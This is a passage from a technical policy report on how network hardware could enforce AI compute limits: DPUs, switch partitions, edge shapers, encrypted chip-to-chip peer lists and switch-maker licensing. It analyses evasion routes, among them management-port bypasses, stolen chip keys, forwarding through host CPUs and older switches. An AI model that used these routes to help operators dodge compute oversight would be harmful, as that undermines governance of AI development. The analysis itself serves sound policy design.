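The throttle would not enforce the 72-chip rule, because it slows a chip by the same amount whether the chip works alone or with 100,000 others, and it does not affect the links between chips. An 80% cut makes a calculation take five times as long, which an operator could offset with roughly five times as many chips. Slowing training without slowing inference would also be hard, since training and the prompt-processing stage of inference both depend on large matrix multiplications.

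These circuits could still help enforce a network limit. One of them, a credit-based rate limiter, requires a credit for every transfer and issues new credits at a fixed rate. A chip designer could put the same circuit at a link port. If it had no software interface, it would avoid the main weakness of the existing counters.

### In the network card

A network card handles packets that carry addresses, so it can limit where data goes as well as how fast. But it handles only its own server's traffic, and NVLink traffic bypasses it.

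An ordinary network card takes its settings from the server, which the operator controls. A DPU has its own processors and can run independently of the server. NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a 400 Gb/s DPU, has a "zero-trust" mode that prevents software on the server from changing the DPU's settings. AMD offers something similar with its Salina DPU, which can sit in the cable path between a server and the network. In that position, it takes only power from the server, needs no driver there, and receives its instructions over the network.

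Cloud companies use these modes when they rent out entire servers. A customer with full control of the server still cannot remove the DPU's limits. Under a compute limit, the operator would be in the customer's position and the verifier would be in the cloud company's position. The DPU would have to accept only firmware and settings signed by the verifier, or by both sides together. Someone would also have to make sure the DPU stayed in place, because data centers routinely replace network cards.

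The engineering company Amodo built a prototype of this approach in 2026, using DPUs to limit the bandwidth of individual server trays. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the prototype a success, but they mention it only briefly and don't give speeds or describe any attempt to defeat it.

Limiting each tray separately is a little awkward for the 72-chip rule. NVIDIA's rack has 18 trays of four GPUs, so an equal share of 1 Gb/s is about 56 Mb/s per tray. If most prompts enter through a few trays, those trays would hit their limits while the others left most of their allowance unused. The DPUs could share one allowance, but coordinating them would add software that the verifier has to trust.

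The server also has network cards other than the DPU. AMD says that in its 2026 rack, the Salina DPU serves the front-end network, while a separate card, the Vulcano 800, connects to the scale-out network. A limit on the DPU alone would miss the heaviest training traffic between racks. The simplest solution is to disconnect the scale-out cards, since a pod under a strict cap has little use for them. All permitted traffic would then go through the DPU.

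*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also considers repurposing the network card so that a secure processor controls the data entering and leaving an AI chip. That would be a much larger project than adding a rate limit to an existing DPU.

### In the packet switch

Switches already isolate groups of chips from one another whenever a cloud company divides a cluster among its customers. Nokia's reference design for AI clusters, for example, has separate sections on isolating servers and isolating individual GPUs. How a switch isolates a group depends on the type of network.

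On NVLink, NVIDIA's fabric management software finds the GPUs in the rack and writes the routing tables for the NVLink switches. By default, all 72 GPUs belong to one partition. An administrator can create smaller partitions by listing the GPUs in each, and NVLink then carries data only between GPUs in the same partition. Because the GPUs connect directly to these switches, the software has an exact list of them and could easily reject any partition with more than 72. This limit would change nothing in the current rack, which has only 72 GPUs, but it would matter for larger NVLink networks. It would not affect the scale-out network.

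InfiniBand also has central management. A program called the subnet manager, which runs on a server or a switch, gives each port an address and writes the forwarding tables of every switch. It also gives each network card a list of partition keys:

1. Every ordinary data packet carries a 16-bit key. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and one shows whether the sender is a full or a limited member.
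2. The receiving card compares the key with its own list and discards the packet if there is no match. Administrators can have many switches make the same check.
3. Full members can communicate with everyone in the partition. Limited members can communicate only with full members.

The subnet manager could enforce the 72-chip rule by giving each pod its own partition key and never putting a card in two pods. The key's 15 bits allow about 32,000 partitions, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would need only about 1,400 pods of 72.

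Partition keys identify network cards, not the GPUs behind them, so the subnet manager cannot confirm how many chips a partition contains. Pods also need to share some services, such as storage. An administrator can make a storage server a full member and the GPU servers limited members, so that the GPU servers can reach the storage but not one another. But the storage server could still pass data between them. Partition keys permit or block traffic without slowing it, so a rule that allows slow links between pods needs a separate bandwidth cap on shared services.

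Ethernet switches can use access lists to block traffic between particular addresses, and they can also slow it down. A shaper holds back packets that exceed a set rate, while a policer discards them. Both commonly use a token bucket, an allowance that refills at r bytes per second and can hold at most b bytes. In any period of t seconds, the switch lets through no more than

r × t + b bytes.

The size of b matters for low-communication training. Lucid would average its 1 Gb/s cap over a minute. If a shaper implements this by letting a pod save up a full minute's allowance, b is 125 MB/s × 60 s = 7.5 GB. The pod could then send about 2 GB, the size of a compressed update for a 72-billion-parameter model, almost at once instead of taking 16 seconds. With a one-second allowance, b would be 125 MB. The choice matters less for very large updates, because the long-term rate is the same.

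A regulator could apply any of these limits to installed switches by changing their settings. But the operator can change the settings back, replace the subnet manager, or connect the servers through another switch. To bind the operator, the switches and management software would have to reject any configuration without the verifier's signature, even after a reset. The verifier would then have to approve routine maintenance, such as replacing a failed card, and could disrupt the whole cluster by withholding approval. Approving spare parts in advance would reduce this problem.

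A switch also can't limit traffic that takes another route, including the front-end network and direct cables between servers. In clusters where each GPU connects to several parallel networks, each switch handles only part of a GPU's traffic, so the caps on those networks would have to add up to the permitted total.

### At the edge of the pod

The fourth option is a separate device on the cable that connects a pod to everything else. Lucid's design puts a traffic shaper there. The shaper needs to measure only traffic volume, so all the data can stay encrypted and the pod can contain any chips or switches.

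Such a device would not need much new technology. AMD describes an appliance that contains several DPUs and carries the traffic of a group of servers. AMD recommends it for networks that can tolerate lower bandwidth and longer delays, a description that fits a capped pod well.

A separate device also makes it easier for two sides that distrust each other to share control. Lucid suggests that each side could supply a shaper, with the two connected in series. The lower limit then applies, so the operator cannot raise the cap by tampering with its own shaper. The verifier's shaper could still delay or block legitimate traffic, or leak information. Network taps, which copy traffic for inspection, can also leak information, so Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, proposes that the operator use its own taps to monitor everything that leaves them. The same safeguard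 could work for a shaper.

One limiter for the whole data center would be cheaper but would not enforce the 72-chip rule, because racks inside the building could still train together at full speed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps on every wire between a cluster and the outside world. The taps record a short fingerprint of the data, so that an auditor can later demand the original and check that it matches. Equipment at the same point could also limit bandwidth. Enforcing the 72-chip rule in a cluster of 100,000 chips would instead take about 1,400 limiters, one for each pod.

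As a rough guide to the difference in cost, Cankaya estimates that taps on the data center's outside link would cost less than 0.01% of the data center, and optical taps inside it roughly 0.2% to 1.5%. The higher range is probably too high for shapers, which do a different job and, if placed at the edge of each pod, would cover far fewer cables than taps throughout the network.

The limiter doesn't restrict any connection that goes around it. Servers often have a separate 1 Gb/s port for remote management. With one such port on each of 18 trays, a rack would have up to 18 Gb/s of extra capacity, 18 times its allowance. Those ports would also have to pass through the limiter or be disconnected. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their monitor would have to cover management networks to be complete.

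They also say an operator must prove that the monitor covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered its readings. Attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its firmware or settings, could help show that the readings are unaltered, but it cannot prove that there is no unmonitored cable. Someone has to inspect the hardware to check for one, and it is easier to inspect the few cables that leave a pod than every connection inside it.

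A pod behind a limiter is also less convenient to use. Lucid would turn each pod into a "pure inference appliance" that only receives requests and returns answers. To search the web or run code, a model would have to describe the action in its answer, and a program outside the pod would carry it out and send back the result as a new request. Lucid expects this to be fairly easy for ordinary text generation but much more disruptive for fine-tuning, interactive debugging and research that uses custom code. Part of this burden comes from Lucid's random routing, so a limiter without random routing could be less restrictive.

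### Which place suits which limit?

| | Chip | Network card or DPU | Packet switch | Edge limiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it can measure | Its own traffic | One server's traffic and the addresses it uses | Traffic and addresses on its ports; on NVLink, also the list of GPUs | The pod's total traffic |
| What already exists | Fixed link speeds, bandwidth counters | Rate limits, zero-trust mode | Partitions, partition keys, shapers | Shapers, DPU appliances |
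| Who controls it today | The maker signs the firmware; the operator installs it | Operator | Operator | Operator, if one is installed |
| Can it be added to installed hardware? | Mostly not | Yes, by replacing cards | Yes, by changing settings | Yes, with some new cabling |
| Main traffic it misses | Data forwarded by the server's processor | NVLink and other cards | Other networks and direct cables | Any link that goes around it |

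A bandwidth cap belongs at the edge of the pod. A limiter there needs no information about individual chips, works with any brand of equipment, and can be controlled by both sides. DPUs are a good way to build it, but a separate appliance is easier to protect than a card in every server.

Switches are the best place to enforce a list of permitted peers in the near term, because NVLink and InfiniBand switches already do this. This works only while the operator cannot edit the list or bypass the switch. A chip that checks its peers' identities cryptographically would be harder to get around but would take longer to develop.

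No single device is in a good position to enforce a limit on the number of chips. NVIDIA's fabric software can count GPUs within one NVLink network but not across a cluster. A more practical way to enforce the 72-chip rule would be for inspectors to count the chips in each pod, disconnect the scale-out network, and put a limiter on the remaining link, which requires continued access to the data center. If a government wants to limit chips it exports to a country where it cannot inspect them, the limit has to be in the chip.

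## Can encrypted links restrict a chip to approved peers?

A chip cannot detect how many GPUs are on the other side of a switch, but it can require each one to prove its identity before exchanging data with it. If the chip also encrypts everything it sends, a GPU that intercepts the traffic cannot read it. Together, these measures could let the chip itself enforce a list of approved peers. AI chips that can encrypt their links at close to full speed are already on sale, but their makers do not appear to use this to enforce any government's list.

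### How two chips check each other

During manufacturing, the chip maker gives each chip a private key, a secret number that never leaves the chip. The chip uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. The maker also signs a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. When chips A and B want to communicate, they first go through mutual authentication, in which each proves its identity to the other, and then set up an encrypted link:

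1. They exchange certificates, and each checks the maker's signature.
2. Each sends the other a new random number to sign. Only the chip with the right private key can produce a valid signature, and a recording of an earlier answer would contain the wrong number.
3. Each sends a signed fingerprint of its firmware. The other compares it with a list of approved versions and stops if there is no match.
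4. They agree on a session key, often by Diffie-Hellman key exchange. A picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, while B picks b and sends gᵇ mod p, where g and p are public and p is a very large prime. Both chips can then calculate gᵃᵇ mod p, but someone who sees only the two messages cannot feasibly do so. The chips sign these messages so that nobody can substitute their own.
5. They encrypt every packet with the session key and attach a tag, a short code calculated from the key and the packet. The receiver discards any packet with a wrong or missing tag.

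The third step is necessary because a genuine chip with modified firmware could pass the first two and then ignore the limit. The fifth step stops an operator from moving the cable to a different chip after two approved chips complete the checks. NVIDIA's GPUs use AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts a message and produces its tag together. Both ends also count the messages, so a recorded packet fails the check if someone resends it, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025).

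### From identity to a peer limit

Restricting a chip to approved peers requires a firmware rule about which certified chips it may accept. Mutual authentication alone is not enough, because every chip the maker sells can have a valid certificate.

Suppose a regulator signs a list containing the public keys of chips A, B, C and D, and the firmware agrees session keys only with chips on that list. The operator buys a fifth chip, E, and connects it to the same switch. E is genuine and its firmware is unmodified, so it passes the first three steps. But E's key is not on the list, so A ends the exchange. E cannot pose as D without D's private key, and it cannot decrypt packets it copies from the switch. The operator cannot add E to the list, because any change would invalidate the regulator's signature.

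The regulator could instead sign only a number, such as a maximum of four chips per group. The operator could then replace D with E without asking anyone. This works only if all members hold the same list and each chip belongs to only one group at a time. Otherwise, D could join A, B and C in one group and E in another, and pass data between the two groups.

A third version puts an expiry date on the list or the cap, which helps when chips are replaced. If D fails, the regulator signs a new list with E in its place, but the old list still has a valid signature. An operator who falsely reported failures could collect many valid lists and move chips from group to group, carrying training results in their memory. Expiry dates limit how long this can continue.

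Petrie and colleagues describe a licence that also states the oldest firmware version a chip may run. The operator can load the licence by any route, so the chip does not need an internet connection. With a three-month licence, an operator could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences reduce that delay but create more work. The chip also needs a clock that the operator cannot change. A counter of operating cycles would be simpler, but an operator could secretly leave chips idle to save up licensed time.

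Larger groups need a more efficient way to manage keys. If each pair of chips has its own session key, four chips need six keys and 72 chips need 2,556. The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* suggests continuous group key agreement for messages between the secure processors. In this method, all members share a key and replace it whenever a chip joins or leaves. The same method could supply keys for the links themselves.

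### Two published designs

In the FlexHEG interim report, the secure processor encrypts outgoing data so that only chosen GPUs can read it, which is how Petrie and colleagues would enforce their cluster-size limit. Their main technical worry was the cost of encrypting so much data. For an H100 they estimated

900 GB/s × 60 operations per byte = 5.4 × 10¹³ operations per second,

or about 3% of the chip's 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. They present this as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it is probably too low for encryption done in software. The H100 reaches that speed only when it multiplies matrices, and the circuits that do this are not suited to the byte substitutions in AES. The estimate also leaves out the tags. In practice, a chip needs separate encryption circuits.

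If encrypting everything proved too expensive, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the secure processors could challenge each other at random moments instead. They warn that this would be more complex and more open to unexpected attacks. For example, an operator might connect an extra chip between challenges.

The 2025 version by O'Gara and colleagues would also encrypt all traffic leaving high-performance chips and limit cluster size by controlling which chips receive the decryption keys. It relies less on new hardware. The H100 already had circuits to encrypt its connection to the server's CPU, and O'Gara and colleagues expected chip makers to add similar ones to the links between GPUs because customers wanted to protect their models from theft. NVIDIA has since added them.

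Both designs could also give a verifier information about a cluster. O'Gara and colleagues are concerned about selective reporting, in which a developer reports some of its chips' computing and hides the rest. Only chips that hold the keys can read traffic on encrypted links, so a signed list of key holders shows which chips could have taken part in a computation, but not which ones did or what they calculated.

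A FlexHEG could provide more, because its secure processor could sign a statement of the group's members and their total speed. It could also attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it, so that the receipts for a finished model add up to the size of the training run. The owner would review anything that leaves the device. If the secure processor blocks whatever the rules forbid, the verifier may not need any reports.

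O'Gara and colleagues leave several practical problems open, including how to combine statements from different kinds of device into one reliable count and how to update a list securely when a chip breaks.

### What manufacturers already sell

Chip makers developed link encryption for confidential computing, which protects a customer's code and data from the company that runs the machine. The customer's program runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the system that the machine's administrator cannot read or alter. Before sending secrets there, the customer checks signed evidence that the hardware is genuine and the firmware is unmodified.

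NVIDIA fuses a private key into each GPU during manufacturing. When the system starts, the GPU and the software driver on the CPU agree on a session key by Diffie-Hellman. Protection for several GPUs at once has taken longer to arrive:

| System | Links it encrypts | Largest protected group |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper, eight-GPU server | GPU to CPU | 8 GPUs |
| NVIDIA Blackwell, eight-GPU server | GPU to CPU, NVLink | 8 GPUs |
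| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | GPU to CPU, NVLink | 72 GPUs |
| UALink 1.0 standard | Chip to chip, through the switches | 1,024 chips |

On Hopper, NVIDIA left NVLink traffic unencrypted to improve performance, although attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches. NVIDIA confirmed on its developer forum that a physical attack could expose this traffic (*Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*). Blackwell has dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink at nearly full speed, and a forum user confirmed that they work across eight GPUs (*How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*). Vera Rubin extends the protection to the whole rack, and NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin chips are in full production.

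NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, a July 2026 post, reports that confidential computing reduced inference throughput on a Blackwell server by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the workload, with an average of just under 4% across 14 settings. The model had 397 billion parameters at one byte each, too many for one GPU's memory, so the test must have used NVLink. NVIDIA attributes the losses mainly to launching work on the GPU and moving data to and from the CPU, not to NVLink encryption. The post gives no figures for training, which uses the links more heavily.

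IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) protects the PCIe link between a GPU and its server, and a companion protocol called TDISP brings the GPU into the customer's trusted environment. Both the CPU and the GPU have to support these protocols. Otherwise, NVIDIA's software encrypts the data and passes it through a shared area of memory, which is slower.

UALink is an open standard for scale-up networks, backed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and others. Its designers first left security to other software, then added a security layer called UALinkSec during drafting, according to Synopsys' *Securing UALink*. As Kalyanasundharam explains in *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification* (2025), UALinkSec encrypts traffic from one chip to another, so the switches in between cannot read it. Checking for altered or replayed messages is optional, and the customer's trusted environment controls the settings.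 Cadence's circuit design for UALinkSec also allows some traffic to bypass encryption. A peer limit would have to make the checks mandatory and remove the bypass.

For scale-out networks, the Ultra Ethernet standard organises security by computing job, according to Synopsys' *How Ultra Ethernet and UALink Enable High-Performance, Scalable AI Networks*. The standard builds on existing encryption protocols and allows hardware to do the encryption. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that NVIDIA's network software can encrypt traffic at up to 800 Gb/s. NVIDIA also runs a public web service that supplies certificates for checking whether a network card is genuine.

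These features protect whoever owns the model and data, and none currently enforces a regulator's list of approved peers. A developer with its own data center can switch confidential computing off, or use it with as many genuine chips as it likes. Operators can also divide a network into partitions, such as UALink's "virtual pods", but they choose the members themselves. To turn link encryption into a peer limit, the chip maker would have to make encryption compulsory and have the firmware reject any peer list the regulator hasn't signed. On chips that already have the encryption circuits, this might require only new firmware. The firmware would also have to stop the operator from going back to an older version without the limit.

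Encrypting NVLink would do little to enforce a 72-chip limit on current racks, because NVLink does not leave the rack. If the network cards encrypt the traffic between racks, the list of approved peers identifies cards, not GPUs. For the list to identify GPUs, each GPU would have to encrypt data for a particular GPU in another rack before the data reaches the network card, as the secure processor does in the FlexHEG design.

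### Approved chips can still pass data on

Even a perfect peer check on the links between GPUs does not stop data from leaving through the host computer. An approved chip can decrypt the data it receives, calculate a result and send that to the host's CPU, which can forward it to another pod. Encrypting the PCIe link between the chip and the CPU does not prevent this, because the CPU is a legitimate recipient.

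An H100 can send about 64 GB/s to its host, so three uncapped chips could together carry the 131 GB/s that a whole pod needs for ordinary training in Scher and Thiergart's Llama example.

O'Gara and colleagues expect such a detour to slow training somewhat, and suggest adding delay to the PCIe connection to discourage it. Delay alone would not be enough, because low-communication training can go ten minutes or more between exchanges of updates, so an extra second would barely slow it. A bandwidth cap like the one in the FlexHEG design would work better, but it has to cover every route on which the chip does not check who receives the data.

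Such a cap could make the CPU's memory almost useless to the GPUs, but encryption could prevent this. Petrie and colleagues would already exempt backups that only the same cluster can decrypt. A chip could likewise store data in the CPU's memory at full speed if only the same cluster could decrypt it. The CPU could not read the data or pass it to another pod in a usable form, so this would not suit training methods in which the CPU does part of the calculation.

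### What a stolen key would allow

If an attacker extracts D's private key, another device can pose as D and sign a false firmware fingerprint. A, B and C would then accept that device and send it data at full speed, and it could forward everything to other pods.

The damage from one stolen key depends on the type of limit. Under a signed list of approved peers, the key works only in its original chip's pod. To link the 780 or so pods of a 100,000-chip cluster, an attacker would need a key from each. Under a simple cap on group size, any genuine chip may join any group, so the attacker could copy one key to about 780 devices and place one in each pod. Detecting the duplicates would require comparing membership across pods. A regulator could prevent this copying from working by recording which pod each key belongs to, but that record would amount to a signed list.

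The usual defense is to make keys very hard to extract. NVIDIA never exposes the GPU's private key to software, but Nertney and Mandakolathur say its confidential computing is not meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, whose provider has little reason to take chips apart, but a government trying to escape a compute limit would have both the motive and the equipment. The FlexHEG memo sets a much higher standard, requiring that no feasible attack can bypass the checks without permanently destroying the chip.

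Petrie and colleagues would fit the FlexHEG enclosure with a system that erases the keys and disables the chip when it detects tampering. IBM and others already sell small security processors with enclosures of this kind, but GPUs produce far more heat than these processors. Petrie and colleagues also do not know whether a state could defeat the best enclosures, or how much that would cost per chip. If the regulator learned that a chip's identity had been stolen, expiring licences would help, because the regulator could leave that identity off the next list.

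### The power of the signer

Whoever signs the lists of approved peers gains power over the owner of the chips. The signer could delay a replacement, favour one company over another, or threaten to let a rival's licences expire. If the signer is a foreign government, a buyer might reasonably hesitate to rely on such chips for anything important.

Petrie and colleagues reply that governments could already exert similar control by allowing only licensed cloud providers to buy powerful chips and making them monitor their customers. They also propose requiring at least k of n parties to sign every update. With five signers and a threshold of three, two signers could not impose a new restriction on their own, and a thief would need three signing keys to forge a list.

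A quorum is less useful against a refusal to renew. Any n − k + 1 signers can block a renewal. That is three of the five in this example, or one if the rules require unanimity. If the chips stop working at expiry, a blocking group can shut down a data center by withholding signatures. If the chips instead fall back to a permanent rule that allows small clusters, as Petrie and colleagues suggest, the owner loses the large cluster but can still serve users. Petrie and colleagues also consider letting outdated chips keep running while updated ones refuse to work with them, but doubt that this would give owners enough reason to update.

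A cap on group size gives the signer much less power than a list, because the signer sets one number for everyone instead of deciding which chips each owner may combine. However, a single stolen key could defeat a cap but not a list. A cap may be good enough in a data center that inspectors can visit, since they can look for impostor devices. The regulator would probably need a list for chips exported to a country that admits no inspectors, though buyers there would have the most reason to object to one.

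## Could the makers of network switches enforce limits?

A regulator could try to enforce a limit through the companies that make network switches instead of supervising every operator. Only a few companies design the fastest switch chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. But many switches go to cloud companies that install their own software, so a switch maker with a large market share can still have little control over its products once they are in use.

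### Who makes what

A finished switch is a box with ports, power supplies, an operating system and one or more switch chips. Some companies make the chips, some make the boxes, and a few do both.

| Company | Designs switch chips | Sells finished switches | Main use in AI clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | Scale-up (NVLink) and scale-out (InfiniBand and Ethernet) |
| Broadcom | Yes, for other companies | Rarely | Scale-out Ethernet, and increasingly scale-up |
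| Marvell | Yes, for other companies | No | Scale-out Ethernet |
| Cisco | Yes | Yes | Scale-out Ethernet |
| Arista | No | Yes | Scale-out Ethernet, and now some scale-up |
| Celestica | No | Yes, largely for big cloud companies | Scale-out Ethernet |

Broadcom's fastest chip, the Tomahawk 6, was the first Ethernet switch chip to carry 102.4 Tb/s and is now in volume production, according to Converge Digest's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6, the First 102.4 Tbps Data Center Switch*. Cisco announced a chip with the same capacity in February 2026. TSMC makes both chips on its 3-nanometre process, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* (2026) for Cisco's and Particle.news' *Broadcom Begins Shipping Tomahawk6 Switch for Next-Gen AI Networks* for Broadcom's. NVIDIA and Marvell have no chip factories either and also rely on TSMC for their most advanced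 chips.

Market share depends heavily on which products are counted. The research firm IDC tracks revenue from all Ethernet switches in data centers, whether they connect AI chips or ordinary servers, but excludes network cards, DPUs and cables (Morgan, *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking*, 2026). IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026) put this market at $10.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Another research firm, Dell'Oro Group, counts only switches in back-end networks, which connect AI chips to one another.

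| Ethernet switch revenue | Period | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| All data-center switches (IDC) | Q2 2025 | NVIDIA 25.9%, contract manufacturers 19.6%, Arista 18.9% |
| All data-center switches (IDC) | Q3 2025 | Contract manufacturers 30.2%, Arista 19.2%, NVIDIA 11.6% |
| All data-center switches (IDC) | Q1 2026 | NVIDIA 21.5%, Arista 20.7%, Cisco about 18% |
| AI back-end networks (Dell'Oro) | 2025 | Celestica and NVIDIA 50% together |
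| AI back-end networks (Dell'Oro) | Q2 2026 | Celestica first, then NVIDIA, Arista and Cisco |

The contract manufacturers in the table build switches and sell them directly to large customers. They were the largest group in the third quarter of 2025 (Butler and Jirovsky, 2025, *Worldwide Ethernet Switch Market Grew 35.2% in the Third Quarter of 2025*). IDC gives no figure for them in early 2026, so NVIDIA ranks first only among named vendors. Cisco's 18% is calculated from its total switch revenue of $4.5 billion, 60.5% of which came from outside data centers.

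IDC also describes early 2026 as the first time NVIDIA led this market, although IDC's *Worldwide Ethernet Switch Market Grew 42.1% in the Second Quarter of 2025* (2025) had already put NVIDIA first. IDC most likely revised its second-quarter figures. It later reported that data-center revenue rose 18.2% between the second and third quarters of 2025, but the vendor figures it published for each quarter imply about the same total, close to $9 billion. These figures are consistent only if IDC had lowered its second-quarter total by roughly $1 billion, and some of the cut may have come out of NVIDIA's share.

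NVIDIA's position is stronger than the Ethernet figures suggest, because it is also by far the largest supplier of InfiniBand. Dell'Oro Group found that Ethernet made up a little over two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters in 2025. If NVIDIA had a quarter of those Ethernet sales and nearly all the InfiniBand sales, it had nearly half of the combined total. Dell'Oro also found that InfiniBand sales are still growing, but much more slowly than Ethernet sales.

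Reliable figures for switch chips are harder to find. Rallies' *Broadcom Debuts Quantum-Safe Gen8 128G Fibre Channel Platforms* cites a JPMorgan estimate that Broadcom has about 80% of the market for high-speed Ethernet switching and routing chips. The article gets the Tomahawk 6's capacity wrong, so it is a weak source. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with IDC's data if it covers all chips. In that data, NVIDIA and Cisco together had almost 40% of data-center switch revenue, and NVIDIA uses its own chips, as Cisco does in many products. The estimate is more plausible as Broadcom's share of the chips that switch makers buy from outside suppliers.

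### What a maker could do

Makers of network equipment already use most of the tools they would need to enforce a compute limit. They use them to earn more from customers or to comply with export law.

| Tool | Existing commercial use |
|---|---|
| Refuse a sale | Makers screen customers against export controls and sanctions lists |
| Limit active ports | Broadcom's Brocade storage switches can ship with some ports disabled until the customer buys a licence |
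| Sign firmware | Cisco, Arista and NVIDIA offer switches that reject software without an approved signature |
| Tie features to a licence | Common. Some Cisco routers hold encrypted traffic to 250 Mb/s until the owner installs an export-controlled licence |
| Report installations | Cisco's licensing system collects reports on the licences each device uses, by file if the site is offline |

The Cisco routers are the closest precedent for a compute limit. A government rule leads Cisco to restrict how fast the customer's own equipment can run. But each router applies the restriction separately, whereas a cluster-size limit would have to account for every switch the operator owns.

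A licence for active ports could enforce a limit if it covered a whole site. In a non-blocking network with two tiers, each endpoint accounts for three switch ports: the one it plugs into, and one at each end of a link to the upper tier. A cluster of 8,192 endpoints therefore needs 24,576 active ports, and a maker could refuse to license more. An operator willing to accept less bandwidth could connect more endpoints with the same number of ports. The network described earlier, which gives each endpoint a third of its full bandwidth, connects 12,288 endpoints with 20,480 ports. The licence would also have to specify the speed of each port, because operators can split fast ports into slower ones. If the operator bought from several makers, someone would have to add up the ports licensed by all of them.

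Licences and signed firmware can enforce limits only if the switch maker controls the software. Arista and Cisco usually supply the operating system with the switch, so they could add a limit to it. Large cloud companies often buy the hardware and the operating system separately. IEEE ComSoc's *Ethernet gains on InfiniBand in data center connectivity market* (2026) describes unbranded "white box" switches from contract manufacturers as the top choice of the largest AI companies. Many run SONiC, an open-source operating system that Microsoft started and that operators can modify. The operator of such a switch holds the signing keys, so signed firmware would protect the operator's software from outsiders.

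Broadcom could avoid this problem by building the limit into the chip, so that ports stay off without a licence, whichever operating system the switch runs. That would apply only to new chips, and Broadcom would need a way to deliver licences to operators that buy their switches from other companies. Celestica, which leads Dell'Oro's ranking, could report where it ships its switches but has much less control over what customers do with them.

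### Why switch makers might be a good control point

A regulator would have fewer devices to track if it followed switches instead of AI chips. In a footnote on costs, AMD estimates that a cluster of 32,000 GPUs needs 1,500 switches based on the Tomahawk 6, or about one for every 21 GPUs. At that ratio, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need about 4,700 switches, and orders of that size are hard to hide from a supplier.

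A buyer refused by one maker would also struggle to find another quickly. In Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*, Sameh Boujelbene of Dell'Oro expects supply to limit this market for at least the next one to two years. The shortage gives makers some freedom to turn customers away, since they can sell the same equipment to someone else.

The strongest version of this argument relies on governments rather than the makers' goodwill. If Broadcom alone imposed a limit, its customers could move to Cisco, Marvell or NVIDIA. But all four are American companies that use the same foundry, TSMC. The US could impose the same rule on all of them, and with Taiwan's help it could stop TSMC from making unrestricted switch chips for anyone else. TSMC would be poorly placed to enforce a limit on cluster size, because it knows who ordered a chip but not which data center will use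 it.

Refusing to sell is the simplest of these measures, but it has the clearest record of failure. *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (The Business Times, November 2026) reported that a data center in China had installed a GB300 NVL72, one of NVIDIA's most powerful racks. US export rules are meant to keep these racks, which contain their own NVLink switches, out of China. Ordinary Ethernet switches would probably be easier to resell, since current US chip rules do not seem to cover them.

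### Why buyers would have other options

Ordinary data centers use the same switches as AI clusters. Spending on switches for AI back-end networks passed spending on front-end networks only in the second quarter of 2026, according to Lightwave, so much of the legitimate demand is still for uses other than connecting AI chips. An operator could order switches for web servers and storage, then use them to connect GPUs. Restricting only the fastest models would leave switches with 200 and 400 Gb/s ports unrestricted, and these still bring in about as much revenue as those with 800 Gb/s ports, according to IDC. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a network of 400 Gb/s switches.

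Even quite old chips would do. Broadcom's Tomahawk 4, which dates from 2019, carries 25.6 Tb/s, a quarter of the Tomahawk 6's capacity. It can serve 256 ports at 100 Gb/s, as TechPowerUp's *Broadcom Ships 25.6 Tbps Network Switch on 7 nm Chip* explains. Suppose an operator wants to give each of 8,192 GPUs 800 Gb/s of bandwidth:

- With Tomahawk 6 chips, one two-tier network of 128-port switches is enough. It needs 192 switches.
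- With Tomahawk 4 chips, the operator can build eight parallel networks and connect each GPU to all of them at 100 Gb/s. Each network needs 64 lower and 32 upper switches, for a total of 8 × 96 = 768.

The older switch chips can do the same job, but it takes four times as many switches. The operator would spend more on electricity, space and cabling, but switches are a small part of the cost of a cluster, and an operator who could not buy newer ones would probably pay the extra. A rule that covers only recent switches would therefore make large clusters more expensive without preventing them.

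Open standards make it easier to change suppliers. Ultra Ethernet adapts ordinary Ethernet to AI traffic, and any company can build equipment for it. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switch complies with the standard and works with any maker's network cards or AI chips, according to StorageReview's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6 Switch Series Unleashing 102.4 Tbps Switching Capacity*. Broadcom's slides *High Performance Ethernet* (2025) list customers' own network cards and Ethernet ports built into a GPU among the possible endpoints. An operator could replace such a switch with a competitor's and keep the rest of the cluster, although the management software might need changes.

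Scale-up networks have been more closed. Operators of NVIDIA's racks cannot swap the NVLink switches for another brand, so NVIDIA has more power over them than any Ethernet supplier has over its customers. Scale-up networks for other chips are becoming more open. In July 2026, HPE began shipping a switch that carries UALink traffic over Ethernet, the approach AMD uses in its own racks. *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia’s AI scale-up networking fabric* (Cooney, 2026) reports that in October, Arista and partners including AMD, Broadcom, Meta and Microsoft published Ethernet designs for scale-up networks. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, found in *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026) that operators had begun to deploy Ethernet widely in scale-up networks by the third quarter. Dell’Oro Group predicts strong adoption of UALink but expects Ethernet to win in the long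 run.

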